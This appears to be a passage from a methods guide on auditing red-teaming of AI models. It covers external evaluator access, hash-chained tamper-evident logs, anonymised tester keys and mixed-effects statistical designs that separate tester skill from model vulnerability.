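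Outside evaluators seldom get this much now. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Evaluators receive full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts only at the highest level, which goes beyond current practice. At the lowest, they get the developer's assertions about its own tests. For example, OpenAI told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Charnock and colleagues worry that transcripts could leak dangerous information or weaknesses in the safeguards. Facts about the testers carry little of that risk, so a developer could share them even at the lowest level. For the riskier material, Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing protections from other industries, including temporary accounts and limiting each person's access to what their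 role requires.

The identity key matches codes to names. An auditor rarely needs it, but might if somebody alleges that a tester had an undisclosed tie to the developer, or that T-07 and T-12 are the same person. A tester who wants public credit could also ask the keeper to confirm their part in the work. The parties should agree before testing starts on when the key may be opened, and the keeper should log every opening. Auditors, however, should be named. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

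### Keeping memos from being rewritten

A few lines of software can show whether anyone changed a dated memo afterwards.

The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same one. A log links its entries by including the previous fingerprint in each new one:

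hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the entry before it, ‖ means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. *Mandato* (2026) uses a chain of this form to log the actions of AI agents. If T-07 changed the prediction of 3 March after seeing the results, that entry's fingerprint and every later one in the log would change.

However, whoever controls the entire log could rewrite the memo and recalculate everything after it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log still requires trust in its operator if the operator also runs the system that the log is meant to check. The solution is to send the latest fingerprint to someone else at regular intervals. A timestamping service can sign it with the time, or the evaluation company can email it to the auditor every evening. The fingerprint doesn't reveal anything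 about the memo to the recipient. The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked timestamps back to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta, and notes that Certificate Transparency, a public log of website security certificates, uses related methods across the internet.

The identity key can use fingerprints too. Before testing, the keeper joins each name to a long random number and publishes the fingerprint of the result. In a dispute, the keeper reveals the name and number, and anyone can check that they produce the published fingerprint. Without the random number, a reader could identify testers by fingerprinting the names of a few hundred known red-teamers and looking for matches.

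A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that guarantees the integrity of the events it records, but states that completeness is not a goal. A tester could run 20 drafts on a private account and log only the last. To make this harder, the testing software can write an entry before it sends the model anything, and the auditor can compare the number of logged runs with the developer's count of requests. A tester could also write down a prediction they don't believe, which no one could detect from a log.

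The log should include decisions as well as technical events. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that approvals, waivers and the reasons for them should be recorded in the same trail as model versions and test results, instead of in emails and informal documents. They provide an open-source Python library for keeping such a trail.

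### Separating the tester from the model

A complete record shows an auditor what one tester did, but not what another tester would have found. Learning that requires several testers to attack the same models. In a crossed design, every tester attacks every model on the same topics, so the analysis can estimate how much of a result comes from the tester and how much from the model.

The statistical model treats the log-odds of success as a sum:

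log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + Mⱼ + Tᵢ + Iᵢⱼ + Qₖ

Here p is the probability that tester i succeeds against model j on topic k, and μ is the overall average. Mⱼ is how easy the model is to attack, Tᵢ is the tester's general skill, and Qₖ is how easy the topic is. Iᵢⱼ, the pairing term, covers any extra success or failure that this tester has against this particular model. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, an analyst could fit it with one line:

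`glmer(success ~ model + (1 | tester) + (1 | tester:model) + (1 | topic), family = binomial)`

The terms in brackets are random effects, which means the analyst treats these testers and topics as samples from larger groups. The models are fixed effects because the aim is to compare these particular models.

The pairing term is easy to leave out. Feffer and colleagues used a crossed design, with every set of instructions tried against every target, but their formula has separate terms for the source document and the target and none for the combination. Their analysis therefore can't show whether a document worked unusually well against one target. Someone could add the term using their data.

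#### What crossing gains

The gain is easiest to see with success rates in place of log-odds. Suppose n testers each hold r conversations with each of two models. The variance of the difference between the models' rates is

2 × (σ²_I / n + σ²_ε / (n × r))

where σ²_I is the variance of the pairing term and σ²_ε is the chance variance of a single conversation. General skill has dropped out, because the same people attacked both models. If half of the testers attack one model and half attack the other, with the same total number of conversations, skill comes back in and each average rests on fewer people:

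2 × ((σ²_T + σ²_I) / (n / 2) + σ²_ε / (n × r))

The rough margins of error below are for six testers. They are based on assumed standard deviations of 10 percentage points for testers' general skill and 5 points for the pairing term, and an assumed average success rate of 30%, which makes the chance variance about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Design | 240 conversations | 480 conversations |
|---|---|---|
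| Every tester attacks both models | ±13 points | ±10 points |
| Three testers attack each model | ±21 points | ±20 points |

Doubling the work barely helps when the testers are split, because the extra conversations come from the same three people on each side.

The same applies to automated testers and judges. In a simulated example from Kishore (2026), *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, three language models scored language learners' written requests, each using four versions of the instructions. Repeated scores from one model with one version agreed closely (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 when other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable. Scoring each request five times with the same model and wording raised this to 0.78, while four scores from two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. An evaluator with a fixed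 budget should therefore usually add another auditor model or seed author before adding runs.

Kishore also shows that reliability depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. With one score from each combination of model and wording, reliability was 0.93 for language models in general and 0.98 for only those three models. In red-teaming, "these six testers found model A easier to attack" is a safer claim than "testers like these would find model A easier to attack", and a report should make clear which claim it makes.

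NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's statistical guidance of February 2026, describes mixed models as established in other fields but not commonly used in AI evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* warns that ignoring groupings in the data can make models appear to differ when they do not.

#### A version for a small team

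Three testers, two models and ten topics make 60 conversations. With a limit of 20 minutes each, they take at most 20 hours, or less than seven per tester. Each tester should attack model A first on five topics and model B first on the other five, because an attack that works on one model is an obvious one to try on the next. The testers should not know which model they are attacking, and should not share attacks until they have all finished. Someone else scores the conversations, and a second person rescores 15 of them. The software saves the transcripts, times and drafts, so each tester only has to write a short prediction beforehand and note anything unusual.

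Three testers are too few to measure how much testers vary. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between the three models was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The team should publish the six success rates, one for each combination of tester and model, instead of a value for ρ. If all three testers find model A easier, the ranking doesn't depend on any one tester. However, three testers would agree by chance a quarter of the time even if the models were equally easy to attack. If the testers disagree, the team should not rank the models.

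Bayesian methods make better use of small samples. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for models of this type, designed to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It does this partly by using data from other groups to inform each group's estimate. With three testers, though, the estimate of how much testers differ will depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumption, so the team should publish that too.

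Someone who works alone can still ask a colleague to repeat ten of the conversations from the same instructions, without seeing the transcripts, and can then publish both sets of results.
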